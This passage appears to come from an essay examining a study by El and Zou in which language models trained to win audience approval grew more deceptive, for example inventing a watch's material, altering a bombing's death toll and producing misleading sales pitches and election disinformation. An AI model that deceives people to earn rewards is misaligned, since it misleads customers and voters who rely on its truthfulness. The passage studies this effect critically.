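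In one case, a trained model told shoppers that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In another, a model changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The models had instructions to stay truthful, and nobody directly rewarded them for lying.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look starker than these figures do. It reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, but Llama became more truthful there. For sales, the abstract pairs a gain from one training method with a rise in deception from the other. Qwen produced about four more misleading sales pitches among 1,024 products.

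The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the audience members by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misleading sales pitches and populist election messages still became more common, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The gain in persuasiveness held with real people in the one case they tested, where readers preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

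The experiment supports one step in the larger argument, that AI can become better at earning rewards which already favour some dishonesty. It did not test the other steps, since the models gained no money, votes or authority. People can also interrupt the process. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election messages, OpenAI's system rejected the job, though they found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

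The result matters most for Davidson's hope that truthful AI advisers would warn people in time. A company that trains advisers on customers' preferences could unintentionally make them less truthful. Customers would correct some of this, because they can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone. They would find it much harder to check advice about whether a new law will leave them with less influence in twenty years.
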